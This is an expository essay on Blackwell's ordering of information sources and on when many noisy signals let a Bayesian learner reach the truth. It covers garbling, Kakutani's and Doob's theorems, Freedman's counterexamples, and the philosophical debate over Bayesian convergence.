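# Blackwell informativeness and learning from many signals: when many noisy sources reveal the truth and when they cannot

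## What it means for one source to be more informative than another

Blackwell informativeness ranks sources of information. One source ranks above another when anyone who has to act on an uncertain fact would do at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever she stands to gain or lose and whatever she believed beforehand. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the theory of this ranking in the early 1950s, and it has become a standard tool of statistics and economic theory.

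The ranking applies to a single medical test or witness, and also to a thousand witnesses taken together. It therefore bears on the older question of when many unreliable reports, pooled, reveal the truth. The laws of large numbers show that they do under certain conditions. But a thousand reports may be hardly more informative than one if they share an error, if the witnesses copied one another, or if someone with an interest in the outcome chose which reports to pass on.

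### A yes-or-no question

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug works. The unknown fact is the state, which here has two possible values. She can consult a laboratory that reports "yes" or "no" and is right 90% of the time in either state. The report she receives is a signal, and the rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state is the experiment. Statisticians also use "experiment" for any source with such a rule, including a thermometer, a newspaper or a human adviser.

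| State | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The drug does not work | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Before the report arrives, the doctor has a prior, her probabilities for the two states. Afterwards she uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. The quickest way to do this is to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal in one state divided by its probability in the other. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, in favour of the drug. If she began at even odds, a "yes" takes her to 9 to 1, a posterior of 90%. If she began by giving the drug a 20% chance, odds of 1 to 4, a "yes" takes her to 9 to 4, about 69%, and a "no" takes her to 1 to 36, just under 3%.

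Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible posteriors average to the prior. With a 20% prior, the doctor should expect a "yes" 26% of the time, and 0.26 × 0.692 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.20. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, calls this the martingale property of beliefs. It holds for every experiment, so a good source and a bad one give the doctor the same average posterior and differ only in how far the posterior tends to move from the prior.

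### Garbling

The simplest way to make a source worse is to add noise to its signals. Suppose the laboratory's report is copied by a clerk who knows nothing about the drug and who, with probability 1/8, writes down the opposite of what he reads. The doctor now sees a correct report if the laboratory was right and the clerk copied it correctly, or if both made a mistake. The probability of a correct report therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8.

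A garbling replaces each signal from a source with a new signal drawn at random, using probabilities that depend on the original signal but not on the state. If P is the original source's table of signal probabilities, with one row per state, the new table is the matrix product PM. Each row of M holds the probabilities of the new signals given one original signal, and sums to 1. The new source can have a different number of signals. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the example of a source with three signals, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. The middle signal is equally likely in both states, so it carries no evidence about which one holds. Replacing it with one of the two outer signals, chosen by a fair coin toss, produces a two-signal source that is right 75% of the time.

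Garbling cannot undo this damage. At even prior odds, the 80% source produces posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2. Altering its reports without looking at the state again can only blend the old signals, so the posterior after any new signal is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2 and cannot reach 0.9.

Whether one source is a garbling of another depends only on their tables of probabilities, not on how the reports were produced. An 80% source is a garbling of a 90% source even if the two laboratories are in different countries. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, separates this comparison from the question of whether the worse source adds anything for someone who already has the better one, which depends on how the two sources' reports are related. If the 80% report is the clerk's copy, it adds nothing, and two reports of "yes" still leave the doctor at 90%. If it comes from a second laboratory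 that has the same table as the clerk's copy but makes errors independent of the first laboratory's, two reports of "yes" have a combined likelihood ratio of 9 × 4 = 36 and take her to 97%.

### Blackwell's theorem

The definition at the start, by usefulness to everyone, looks impossible to check, since there is no end of possible decisions. Whether one table is a garbling of another is a finite calculation. Blackwell's theorem makes the two questions one. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, give it compactly. For two experiments P and Q about the same finite set of states, these three conditions are equivalent:

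1. In every decision problem, a person who updates by Bayes' rule can expect at least as high a payoff with P as with Q.
2. Q is a garbling of P.
3. The distribution of posteriors under P is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution under Q.

When these conditions hold, P Blackwell dominates Q. A decision problem consists of a prior, a set of actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. A mean-preserving spread scatters each value in a distribution around itself without changing its average. In the running example, the 80% source produces posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2. Moving the 0.8 to 0.9 with probability 7/8 and to 0.1 with probability 1/8 keeps the average at 0.8. Moving the 0.2 to 0.1 with probability 7/8 and to 0.9 with probability 1/8 likewise keeps its average at 0.2. The result is the distribution of posteriors that the 90% source produces. The fractions match the clerk's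 because, at even prior odds, 7/8 is also the chance that the laboratory wrote "yes" given that the clerk's copy reads "yes".

A garbling can never be worth more than the original source, because anyone who has the original can imitate the garbling. A doctor with the 90% source can reverse each report with probability 1/8, as the clerk does, and then follow whatever plan she would have followed with the 80% source. Her results will have the same probabilities in each state as if she had used the 80% source, so she can always do at least as well, and she can usually do better with a different plan. This holds whatever her prior and the stakes.

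The third condition leads to the same conclusion because the expected payoff from the best action is a convex function of the posterior. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the posterior, and the best action's payoff is the highest of these lines at each point, so its graph bends upward or runs straight. Spreading out the posteriors therefore never lowers the average payoff. If the doctor must guess the state and earns 1 for a correct guess, her average payoff is 0.5 with no source, 0.8 with the worse source and 0.9 with the better.

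The converse is harder to prove. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, shows that if Q is not a garbling of P, some decision problem must favour Q. With finitely many signals, the argument starts from the set of all experiments that can be produced by garbling P. This set is convex, because a mixture of two garblings is again a garbling, and Q lies outside it. A hyperplane, the flat surface that generalises a line in the plane, therefore separates Q from the set. This means we can assign a number to every pair of state and signal so that the sum of Q's probabilities, weighted by these numbers, is larger than the same sum for any garbling of P. The decision problem has one action for each of Q's signals, and an action's payoff in a state is the number for that state and signal, divided by the state's prior probability. Someone who has Q and takes the action matching the signal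 she sees gets the larger sum as her expected payoff. Someone who has P must choose her action from P's signals without seeing the state, so any rule she follows produces a garbling of P and earns less.

Börgers reaches the same conclusion using a game. One player chooses a decision rule based on Q's signals, trying to expose a difference between Q and a garbled P, and the other chooses the garbling. If P is at least as useful as Q in every problem, the second player has an adequate reply to each decision rule. In equilibrium, a single garbling is then an adequate reply to every rule, which is possible only if it turns P into an exact copy of Q.

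Several people developed the theorem over about four years. In 1949 the mathematicians Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman proposed comparing experiments by the expected losses that a statistician could attain with each. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, cited their work as a private communication and added a second comparison, by garbling, which he called sufficiency. He proved that garbling implies lower value for any finite number of states, but he could prove the converse only for two. Sherman and the statistician Charles Stein then proved the converse for any finite number of states when the experiments have finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction on outcomes. Some authors, including van Rooyen (2025) in *On Experiments*, therefore call the result the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem.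 Sherman had also pointed out that a special case of the 1951 results already appeared, "somewhat disguised", in *Inequalities*, the 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya.

Later work has shown that the result depends little on its original setting. The first condition ranges over all priors, all sets of actions and all payoffs, but Perez-Richet (2017), in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem*, obtained the equivalence by varying only the payoffs, with the prior and the actions held fixed. The payoffs also need not be practical. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) considered a person who cares only about accuracy, measured by a proper scoring rule, which grades stated probabilities so that honest ones have the best expected score. Such rules correspond to convex functions, so one experiment is at least as good as another under every such rule exactly when it Blackwell dominates the other.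 The same holds across measures of remaining uncertainty, of which QuantEcon treats Shannon entropy as one case among many. Starting from even odds, where the uncertainty is 1 bit, the 90% source leaves an average of 0.47 bits and the 80% source leaves 0.72. Some other orders can also be described equivalently in terms of value or noise. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) characterises them as the orders whose value functions form a class closed under taking the larger of any two.

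### Sources that no one can rank

For many pairs of sources, decision makers would not all prefer the same one. For example, two sources might report on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. Source A is right with probability 0.75, whichever answer is true. Source B reveals the true answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns a blank, so the learner knows when it has revealed the answer.

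Someone who must guess and earns 1 for a correct answer expects to earn 0.75 with A. With B, she knows the answer 30% of the time and tosses a coin the rest of the time, so she expects to earn only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Now suppose she can either act or do nothing. Acting gains 1 if the state is "yes" and loses 9 if it is "no", while doing nothing yields 0. She should act only when her posterior for "yes" is above 90%. A never raises it above 75%, where acting would lose 1.5 on average, so she ignores A and it is worth 0 to her. B reveals a "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. She acts only then, so B is worth 0.15 to her and is the better source for this decision. Since each source is better for some decision, neither dominates the other, and the Blackwell order is therefore partial.

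It would be natural to break the tie with some overall measure of informativeness, but the choice of measure then decides the outcome.

| Criterion | Source A | Source B | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the state, 1 for a correct answer | 0.75 | 0.65 | A |
| Act or refrain, gain 1 or lose 9 | 0 | 0.15 | B |
| Guess as above, or take 0.75 for certain | 0.75 | 0.825 | B |
| Average squared error of a stated probability (lower is better) | 0.1875 | 0.175 | B |
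| Average entropy remaining, in bits (lower is better) | 0.81 | 0.70 | B |

B does better in four of the five rows, but that does not help someone who has to guess the state. The disagreement goes away only if B improves enough to reveal the state at least half the time. Its owner can then toss a coin at every blank and produce a report that is right at least 75% of the time, so B dominates A. A could not dominate B even if B revealed the state only one time in a thousand, because no garbling of A's reports can produce certainty. Tamuz gives a similar pair, in which a measurement of the state with bell-curve noise can dominate a two-signal source if that source is inaccurate enough. A two-signal source that ever errs can never dominate the measurement, because the measurement's extreme readings are stronger evidence than either of the two signals.

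Immorlica and colleagues observe that the order also doesn't show how much better the better source is. One way to measure this is the deficiency, introduced by the statistician Lucien Le Cam. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, the deficiency of one source relative to another is the largest amount by which the second can outperform the first in any decision problem. It also equals the smallest error with which someone could imitate the second source by garbling the first, where the error is the largest difference in the probability of any event, in the state where that difference is greatest. Wang extends this equality from single sources to sets of them. A's largest lead over B is 0.10, in the plain guess, and B's largest lead over A is 0.075, when the learner can choose a certain payoff of 0.75.

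When there are two states and each source has only two signals, Blackwell found a test that can be done by eye. Each source produces two posteriors, one on either side of the prior, and one source dominates another exactly when its pair encloses the other's. Blackwell applied the test to a sampling problem, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose 10% of a population carry a gene variant and 30% have a disease. Either the two are unrelated and 3% of people have both, or they are related and 6% have both. An investigator who starts at even odds can examine one person from any of four groups. Examining a carrier for the disease moves the investigator's probability that the two are related to 0.36 or 0.67, and examining a non-carrier moves it to 0.47 or 0.51. Examining a patient for the gene moves it to 0.47 or 0.67, and examining a healthy person moves it to 0.36 or 0.51. Sampling carriers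 therefore dominates the other three options, and sampling non-carriers is the least informative. Neither patients nor healthy people dominate the other. Blackwell concluded that, in general, the investigator should sample people with the rarest characteristic.

With three or more states, a source that seems much stronger than another can fail to dominate it. Blackwell considered a source that gives a positive signal with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states, which tells the first state from the third without error. It does not dominate a source whose corresponding probabilities are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52, hardly more than noise. If the three states are equally likely at first, the strong source leaves the probability of the middle state at exactly 1/3 after either signal, so its owner learns nothing about a bet on that state. The weak source moves that probability slightly. The option to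 take a bet that wins 2 if the middle state is true and loses 1 otherwise is therefore worth 0 with the strong source and about 0.003 with the weak one.

A learner who can choose her source after she knows what decision she faces has less need for a complete ranking. Wang studies sets of sources for such a learner. In one of his examples, there are three equally likely states, one source reveals whether the first is true, and another reveals whether the third is. For a question about the first state, the first source is worth 1 and the second is worth 2/3. For a question about the third state, the values are reversed. A third source picks one of these two at random and discloses which, and it is worth 5/6 for either question. Neither of the first two sources dominates this mixture, but a learner who can choose between them does at least as well as she would with the mixture in every decision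 problem.

### Many signals and complete learning

A collection of signals is itself a signal. If the doctor receives reports from a hundred laboratories, she can treat the whole list as one observation, and the probabilities of each possible list in each state define an experiment. Everything above applies to this combined experiment, but specifying it requires knowing the joint distribution of the reports in each state.

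The simplest assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the state is known, knowing one signal doesn't help predict another. The probability of a pair of signals in a given state is then the product of their separate probabilities in that state. The signals are still correlated overall because they all depend on the state. Two laboratories that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree 82% of the time, mostly because both are right. Under this assumption likelihood ratios multiply, or, as Tamuz puts it, their logarithms add. Blackwell proved that if each source in one list dominates its counterpart in another list, and the sources within each list are conditionally independent, the first list as a whole dominates the second. So the investigator who examines a hundred carriers is better off than one who examines any other hundred people from the four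 groups. Sources that cannot be ranked on one draw may still be rankable when the learner draws from each of them many times.

Sacksteder (1968), in *On Products of Experiments*, studied how such combinations behave as the number of observations grows. Complete learning means that the posterior probability of the true state tends to 1 as signals accumulate, whichever state is true. It requires identification, which means that different states produce different long-run patterns of signals, so that unlimited data could distinguish them. The source that reveals only whether the first of three states is true fails this test even though it makes no errors, because no number of observations from it changes the relative probability of the second and third states. When the signals are conditionally independent draws from one experiment, identification holds exactly when no two states have the same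 signal probabilities. The posterior then converges to the truth by the law of large numbers, however weak each signal is, as Tamuz shows for two states.

The most informative experiment in the Blackwell order is the one that reveals the state. It dominates every other experiment because a person who knows the state can simulate any source by drawing signals with the probabilities listed for that state in the source's table. The least informative experiments are those whose signals have the same probabilities in every state. A new signal never makes the learner's combined experiment less informative, because she can always ignore it, and ignoring a signal is a garbling. She learns completely when the combined experiment approaches the one that reveals the state.

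Wang's framework defines "approaches" precisely. He represents each source by the distribution of posteriors it produces from a fixed prior, and a sequence of sources approaches a limit when the average of every continuous function of the posterior approaches its average under the limit. For a yes-or-no question at even odds, the revealing experiment produces a posterior of 0 or 1 with equal probability. One report from a 90% accurate laboratory produces 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Two conditionally independent reports produce 0.012 or 0.988 with probability 41% each, and 0.5 with the remaining 18%, when the laboratories disagree. Further reports move more of the probability toward 0 and 1. Because the value of a source in any decision problem is the average of a continuous function of the posterior, the learner's expected payoff in every decision problem approaches that of someone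 who knows the state.

The doctor's posterior can also stop short of certainty. Suppose a thousand newspapers reprint the first laboratory's report. She sees either a thousand reports of "yes" or a thousand of "no", and either pattern can occur in either state, so identification fails. The combined experiment is equivalent to the single report, and her posterior stays at 90% from the first newspaper to the thousandth.

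## Many independent labels of known accuracy

The doctor learned nothing new from the thousand newspapers because they all repeated one laboratory. Suppose instead that many people label a statement as true or false, and that their labels are independent conditional on whether the statement is true. Each person is correct with probability 0.75, whether the statement is true or false, and the learner knows this probability.

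A label of "true" has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3 in favour of the statement, and a label of "false" has a ratio of 1/3. A "true" and a "false" cancel out, so the learner only needs to track the difference between their counts. Each correct label in excess of the incorrect ones multiplies the odds on the correct answer by 3. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) derives the same rule for any accuracy q above 1/2, with q/(1 − q) in place of 3.

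Among 20 labels, the learner should expect 15 correct and 5 wrong. That lead of 10 turns even odds into 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. A 12 to 8 split gives odds of only 81 to 1, and in about 1.4% of samples of 20, the correct labels do not outnumber the wrong ones.

The total number of labels doesn't matter once she knows the lead. A split of 505 to 495 also gives odds of 59,049 to 1. Such an even split is very unlikely in either state if people are right three-quarters of the time, but it affects the odds only through the ratio of its probabilities in the two states. In practice she would begin to doubt the figure of 0.75, but here she knows it for certain.

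### The law of large numbers for log-likelihood ratios

Over many labels, it is easier to add the logarithms of the likelihood ratios than to multiply the ratios. A correct label adds ln 3, or 1.099, to the log-odds on the correct answer, and a wrong label subtracts the same amount. The average change per label is 0.75 × 1.099 − 0.25 × 1.099 = 0.549 nats, where one nat is the amount of evidence that multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Twenty labels add an average of 10.99 nats, the logarithm of 59,049.

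The average of independent draws from one distribution tends to that distribution's expected value with probability 1, by the strong law of large numbers. The log-odds after n labels, divided by n, therefore tend to 0.549, so the log-odds grow without limit and the posterior probability of the correct answer tends to 1. The same argument works whether the statement is true or false, so learning is complete.

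Chance still moves the log-odds up and down, but their standard deviation is only about 0.95 times the square root of n, so it grows more slowly than the drift. After 20 labels the log-odds average 11.0 with a standard deviation of 4.3, and after 2,000 they average 1,099 with a standard deviation of 43. The prior matters even less in the long run because it contributes a fixed amount. A learner who starts with odds of a million to one against the correct answer begins at −13.8 nats, which 25 labels offset on average.

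The drift has a name and a general formula. If P is the distribution of signals in the true state and Q is their distribution in an alternative state, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible signals x. For the labels this is 0.75 ln 3 + 0.25 ln(1/3) = 0.549. Tamuz uses it to state the two-state result for any experiment whose signals are all possible in both states: the log-odds against the false state, divided by the number of signals, tend to the KL divergence.

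The divergence can depend on which state is true. Suppose labellers call 90% of true statements true, but also call 50% of false statements true. Each label then provides an average of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats if the statement is true, and 0.51 nats if it is false. The learner identifies a false statement faster because true statements are rarely labelled "false", which makes that label strong evidence. If some signal is possible in the true state but impossible in the alternative, the divergence is infinite, and seeing that signal once rules out the alternative.

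Complete learning doesn't require the labellers to be good, because the KL divergence is positive whenever the two distributions differ at all. The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) measures the evidence for the false state. When the signals come from P, the average of this ratio is ΣP(x)Q(x)/P(x) = ΣQ(x) = 1. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)), which is minus the KL divergence, is below log 1 = 0 unless the ratio is the same for every signal. That happens only when P and Q are identical, so otherwise the evidence for the false state drifts downward.

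The average ratio for the wrong answer after one label is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1. The average stays at exactly 1 after any number of labels, even though the ratio tends to 0 with probability 1, because very rare runs of wrong labels produce enormous ratios. The logarithm of the ratio shows what happens in a typical sample.

If each labeller is right with probability 1/2 + d, the drift is 2d ln[(1 + 2d)/(1 − 2d)]. This is close to 8d² when d is small, so halving a small d roughly quadruples the number of labels the learner needs. At 51% accuracy the drift is 0.0008 nats, and she needs about 13,700 labels to get as much evidence as 20 labellers at 75% provide. A labeller is useless only at exactly 50% accuracy. One who is right 25% of the time is as useful as one who is right 75% of the time, provided that the learner knows the accuracy, because she can reverse the labels.

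With more than two states, the learner can compare the true state with each false one separately. If there are finitely many, the posterior probability of each false state relative to the true one falls at its own rate, and it falls most slowly for the false state with the smallest KL divergence. These rates describe how the posterior changes along a typical sequence of labels. The Chernoff information instead gives the rate at which the probability of a wrong guess falls.

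### Sources that grow weaker

A learner who has consulted the best sources may have to turn to worse ones. Suppose source i is right with probability 1/2 + d_i in either state, and the sources still err independently. The drift now varies by source, with source i contributing about 8d_i² nats. This suggests that whether learning is complete depends on the sum of the squared margins, Σd_i².

Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 theorem on infinite products of probability distributions confirms this. If the accuracies all stay below some fixed bound less than 1, learning is complete exactly when the sum of d_i² is infinite. The bound excludes a source that is always right, which would reveal the truth by itself even if the sum were finite.

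The proof measures how much the two states' signal distributions overlap. The Hellinger affinity of P and Q is the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all signals. It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no signal is possible in both states. For source i it is

2√[(1/2 + d_i)(1/2 − d_i)] = √(1 − 4d_i²).

Because the sources are conditionally independent, the affinity of the whole list of labels, A, is the product of the separate affinities.

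The affinity A bounds the learner's error probability e from above and below. If she starts at even odds and guesses the more probable state, she errs when the true state is the one that makes her list of labels less probable. So e is half the sum, over all lists, of the smaller of each list's two probabilities. The smaller of two probabilities is at most their geometric mean, so e ≤ A/2. The smaller probabilities add up to 2e and the larger ones to 2 − 2e, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives A² ≤ 4e(1 − e). The error probability therefore tends to 0 if and only if A does.

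The logarithm of A is half the sum of ln(1 − 4d_i²). Each term of the sum is at most −4d_i² and, as long as the accuracies are bounded away from certainty, at least some fixed multiple of −4d_i². The logarithm therefore tends to minus infinity, and A to 0, exactly when the sum of d_i² is infinite. An error probability that tends to 0 also implies complete learning, because the learner's chance of error after seeing the labels is the smaller of her two posterior probabilities, and the average of this smaller probability can tend to 0 only if the posterior approaches 0 or 1.

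One sequence of sources can reveal the truth while a similar one does not, even if both start with a source that is right 90% of the time and their accuracy then falls toward that of a coin toss.

| Margin of source i | Accuracy of sources 1, 4 and 100 | Sum of squared margins | Error with unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4/√i | 90%, 70%, 54% | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.4/i | 90%, 60%, 50.4% | 0.26 | Between 6.2% and 10% |

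In the first sequence the squared margins are 0.16/i. Their sum grows without limit, but very slowly. The bound A/2 limits the error to 3.5% after a thousand sources and 0.4% after a million. Thirty-four sources that are each 75% accurate would give the same 0.4% bound.

In the second sequence the squared margins are 0.16/i², so A² converges to the product of the terms 1 − 0.64/i², which is sin(0.8π)/(0.8π), or 0.234. Therefore 4e(1 − e) is at least 0.234, and e is at least 6.2%. The first source alone errs 10% of the time, so all the later sources together can reduce the error by at most 3.8 percentage points. The average evidence from all the sources, measured by KL divergence, totals about 2.6 nats, of which the first source provides 1.8. The next four sources cannot outweigh the first even if they all contradict it.

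Every source in this second sequence is better than chance, and the margins, 0.4/i, add up to infinity. These two conditions are therefore not enough for the labels to reveal the truth. By Kakutani's theorem, when the squared margins have a finite sum and no source is perfect, the posterior converges with probability 1 to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

### Theorems for more general states and signals

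Several theorems from the middle of the twentieth century extend complete learning beyond labels with two values and statements with two possible states. Joseph Doob proved the most general of them in 1949. In Liang's presentation, the state can be a point in any of a large class of spaces. For example, it could be the bias of a coin, anywhere between 0 and 1. If the signals are conditionally independent draws from one experiment and identification holds, then with probability 1 under the learner's own prior, her posterior concentrates ever more tightly around the true state.

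Doob's argument uses the martingale property instead of calculating a drift. The learner's expected value for any quantity has this property, as her probabilities do, and Doob's convergence theorem shows that such expectations converge. Because of identification, the full infinite sequence of signals would reveal the state, so the expectations based on the first n signals must converge to the true value as n grows.

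Because the theorem holds "under the learner's own prior", it allows exceptional states in which she never learns, as long as her prior gives them a total probability of zero. If there are finitely many states and she gives each a positive probability, there are no exceptions. The statistician Leonard Savage based an argument on this case in 1954. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) summarises it as the claim that a Bayesian who doesn't rule out the truth will eventually learn it from informative signals. Two people who see the same signals will then eventually agree, however different their priors.

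When there is a continuum of states, a prior can give probability zero to almost all of them. Liang gives the example of a learner who is certain that an unknown number is 0. She will never learn any other value, but Doob's theorem still holds for her because she gives all other values probability zero. A learner whose prior excludes the truth may also never settle on an answer, even a wrong one. Suppose she considers only labellers who are right 75% of the time, but the actual labellers toss fair coins. Each label then moves her log-odds up or down by 1.1 with equal probability, and her posterior swings forever between near-certainty of "true" and near-certainty of "false".

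In 1962, Blackwell and the mathematician Lester Dubins proved a result about two people's forecasts of future signals that doesn't require the signals to be conditionally independent. If the two people agree at the start on which events have probability zero, their forecasts merge as they see more signals. This means that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all future events, tends to 0, even when those include events that depend on the whole infinite future.

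For example, two people might watch tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is unknown. One considers every possible chance equally likely and so gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss. The other strongly expects the coin to favor heads, with a prior density proportional to the eighth power of the chance of heads, and so gives heads a probability of 0.9. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 0.58 and 0.75. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are 0.600 and 0.603.

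The condition on zero-probability events matters here too. Suppose a third person is certain that the coin is fair. She gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being exactly one half, while the first person gives this probability 0 because one half is a single point in a continuum. If the coin is fair, their forecasts of the next toss will become nearly equal, but they will always disagree completely about whether the long-run share is exactly one half.

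Two people can come to make the same forecasts of future signals and still disagree about the state. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people who are unsure how signals relate to states can interpret the same signals differently.

### Signals with infinitely many values

The statistician David Freedman found in the 1960s that whether a learner can close the gap in Doob's theorem by spreading her prior widely enough depends on the number of possible signals. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) sets out the results for a chance process whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. A prior is consistent at a particular set of probabilities if, when those probabilities are the true ones, the posterior concentrates around them with probability 1. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, a prior is consistent at the truth exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of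 the truth, however small. A prior with full support meets this condition everywhere, so a learner who starts with one will learn the truth with probability 1, whatever the truth is.

When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior with full support does not guarantee that the learner will find the truth. For any two distributions, Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, but makes the learner certain of the second in the long run when the first is true.

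Rare signals cause the trouble. Suppose that each signal is the number of tosses until a machine's fair coin first lands heads. The learner gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. She spreads the other half over hypotheses in which the coin is fair but the count cannot exceed a limit k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For large k such a hypothesis is very close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability. But for every k, a count above k is certain to occur eventually and rule out the hypothesis with that limit.

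The outcome depends on how fast the prior weights fall as k rises. Suppose the weights are proportional to exp(−4^k). After 1,000 signals the largest count will be about 10, so only limits of about 10 or more remain possible, and their prior weight is around e^(−1,000,000). The signals favour a fair coin over the biased one by only 0.29 nats each, or 288 nats in total, which is far too little to offset that prior. More signals make the problem worse, and the learner becomes certain that a fair coin is biased.

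This prior is contrived, but Freedman showed in 1965 that, in a topological sense, nearly all priors on infinitely many outcomes have full support and still fail for all but a negligible set of distributions. Diaconis and Freedman found in 1986 that priors in ordinary use could fail too. In one of their problems, a statistician wants to locate the centre of a symmetric distribution of measurement errors without knowing its shape. With a standard kind of prior over the shapes, the posterior keeps moving between two wrong locations for some error distributions.

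Freedman also identified priors that succeed with infinitely many outcomes, so learning is possible there with a carefully chosen prior. Belot reports a rule of thumb among statisticians that full support is enough when a finite list of numbers describes the unknown state, but not when the state is something like an entire curve. None of these failures can affect the true-or-false labels, since each label has only two possible values.

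### Certainty of reaching the truth

Doob's theorem implies that a Bayesian who applies it to her own beliefs must be certain in advance that she will reach the truth, which some philosophers find disturbing. The philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman pointed out that this certainty is only her own expectation and doesn't guarantee success. Belot's later paper "Bayesian Orgulity" argues that the certainty is itself a fault.

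Belot considers a learner who sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. She wants to know whether the sequence has some property that no finite number of digits can confirm or refute, such as eventually becoming constant. Suppose she is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would raise her probability for the property to at least 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. An opponent choosing the digits could then alternate forever between blocks that raise it and blocks that lower it, and she would never settle on an answer.

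In a topological sense, most sequences are like this. Meagre sets, which topologists regard as negligibly small, can be defined by a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence by a finite block of digits. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can always force the final sequence to lie outside it. Here the second player can always add the two blocks that change the learner's mind, so the sequences on which the learner succeeds form a meagre set. Yet by the convergence theorem, the learner's prior must give that set probability 1.

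Belot objects that a Bayesian cannot admit any chance that she will fail, even if she knows how many sequences would defeat her. The failures themselves are not the problem, since every other method of guessing has similar ones. Belot also anticipates the reply that rational people should avoid open-minded priors, and answers that someone observing a system that is probably chaotic but might be periodic has good reason to keep both possibilities open, however long the record is.

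The objection is weaker for the labels than for the digits. Someone learning the digits is certain to succeed only according to her own prior. With the labels, the law of large numbers gives convergence with probability 1 in each state separately, whatever her prior. Belot likewise treats learning the bias of a coin as an easy problem where success is almost guaranteed.

The labels also cast doubt on using topology to judge what a learner should expect. In the same game, the second player can always add a long run of "true" and then a longer run of "false". Topologically typical sequences of labels therefore have no long-run frequency, and the learner's posterior would keep swinging on them. Anyone who expected such sequences would also have to reject the law of large numbers.

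In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger (2015) similarly replies that topology studies closeness and limits while probability measures rational belief, and that no general principle requires topologically large sets to have positive probability. Huttegger adds that nobody can be open-minded about everything, because there are uncountably many infinite sequences and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Closed-mindedness can also be reasonable. For example, a learner watches independent tosses of a coin whose bias she believes to be a rational number. Once she has seen both a head and a tail, she gives probability zero to the sequence ever becoming constant, which seems reasonable.

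Huttegger's main point is that nobody ever observes an infinite sequence. Infinite sequences are idealisations of very long finite ones. Huttegger therefore proposes a framework that ignores distinctions no finite set of observations could reveal, and argues that most of the worry disappears within this framework.

Adam Elga's reply, published in 2016, instead drops countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable collection of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. The convergence theorem relies on this rule. Without it, there can be a fair lottery over all the positive integers, in which each number has probability zero. Suppose that a learner gives probability 1/2 to a sequence of fair coin tosses and 1/2 to a sequence that begins as fair tosses but changes permanently to zeros at a stage chosen by this lottery. The chance that the change has happened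 by any given stage is zero, so the digits have the same probabilities under both hypotheses and her posterior stays at 1/2 forever. She can be certain in advance that she will not learn which hypothesis is true, which satisfies Belot's demand for humility.

However, *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest priors of Elga, and those that Nielsen and Stewart proposed in 2019, allow a learner to become certain of something false. Suppose the second hypothesis in the example is instead that the sequence consists of zeros up to the lottery's stage and fair tosses after it. Under this hypothesis, the probability that a one has appeared by any given finite stage is zero. If the hypothesis is true, a one will still appear eventually, and the learner will then become certain that the sequence was fair tosses all along. Before she began, she gave probability 1/2 to being misled in this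 way. A learner who keeps countable additivity gives such deception probability zero.

Other replies try to allow for modesty while giving up less. Brian Weatherson argued in 2015 that a modest Bayesian should hold imprecise probabilities, which are ranges of values instead of single numbers. Huttegger's *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) keeps both precise probabilities and the classical theorem. It replaces the infinite sequence with one whose length is a "nonstandard" number, larger than any ordinary integer. A learner can then ask whether the evidence from ordinary, finite stages is enough to approximate the truth.

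Whether limited evidence is enough depends on the hypothesis. If it concerns the last digit of the sequence, a learner who believes the digits are fair tosses stays at 1/2 until she sees that digit. If it concerns the long-run frequency of ones, limited evidence can plausibly bring her as close to the answer as she likes. In this framework, she expects to converge exactly when she believes that the stages beyond all ordinary numbers would add nothing of substance about the hypothesis. She can therefore expect to converge on the frequency but not on the last digit. The correct answer to a labelled statement is like the frequency, because a limited number of labels brings her as close to certainty as she likes.

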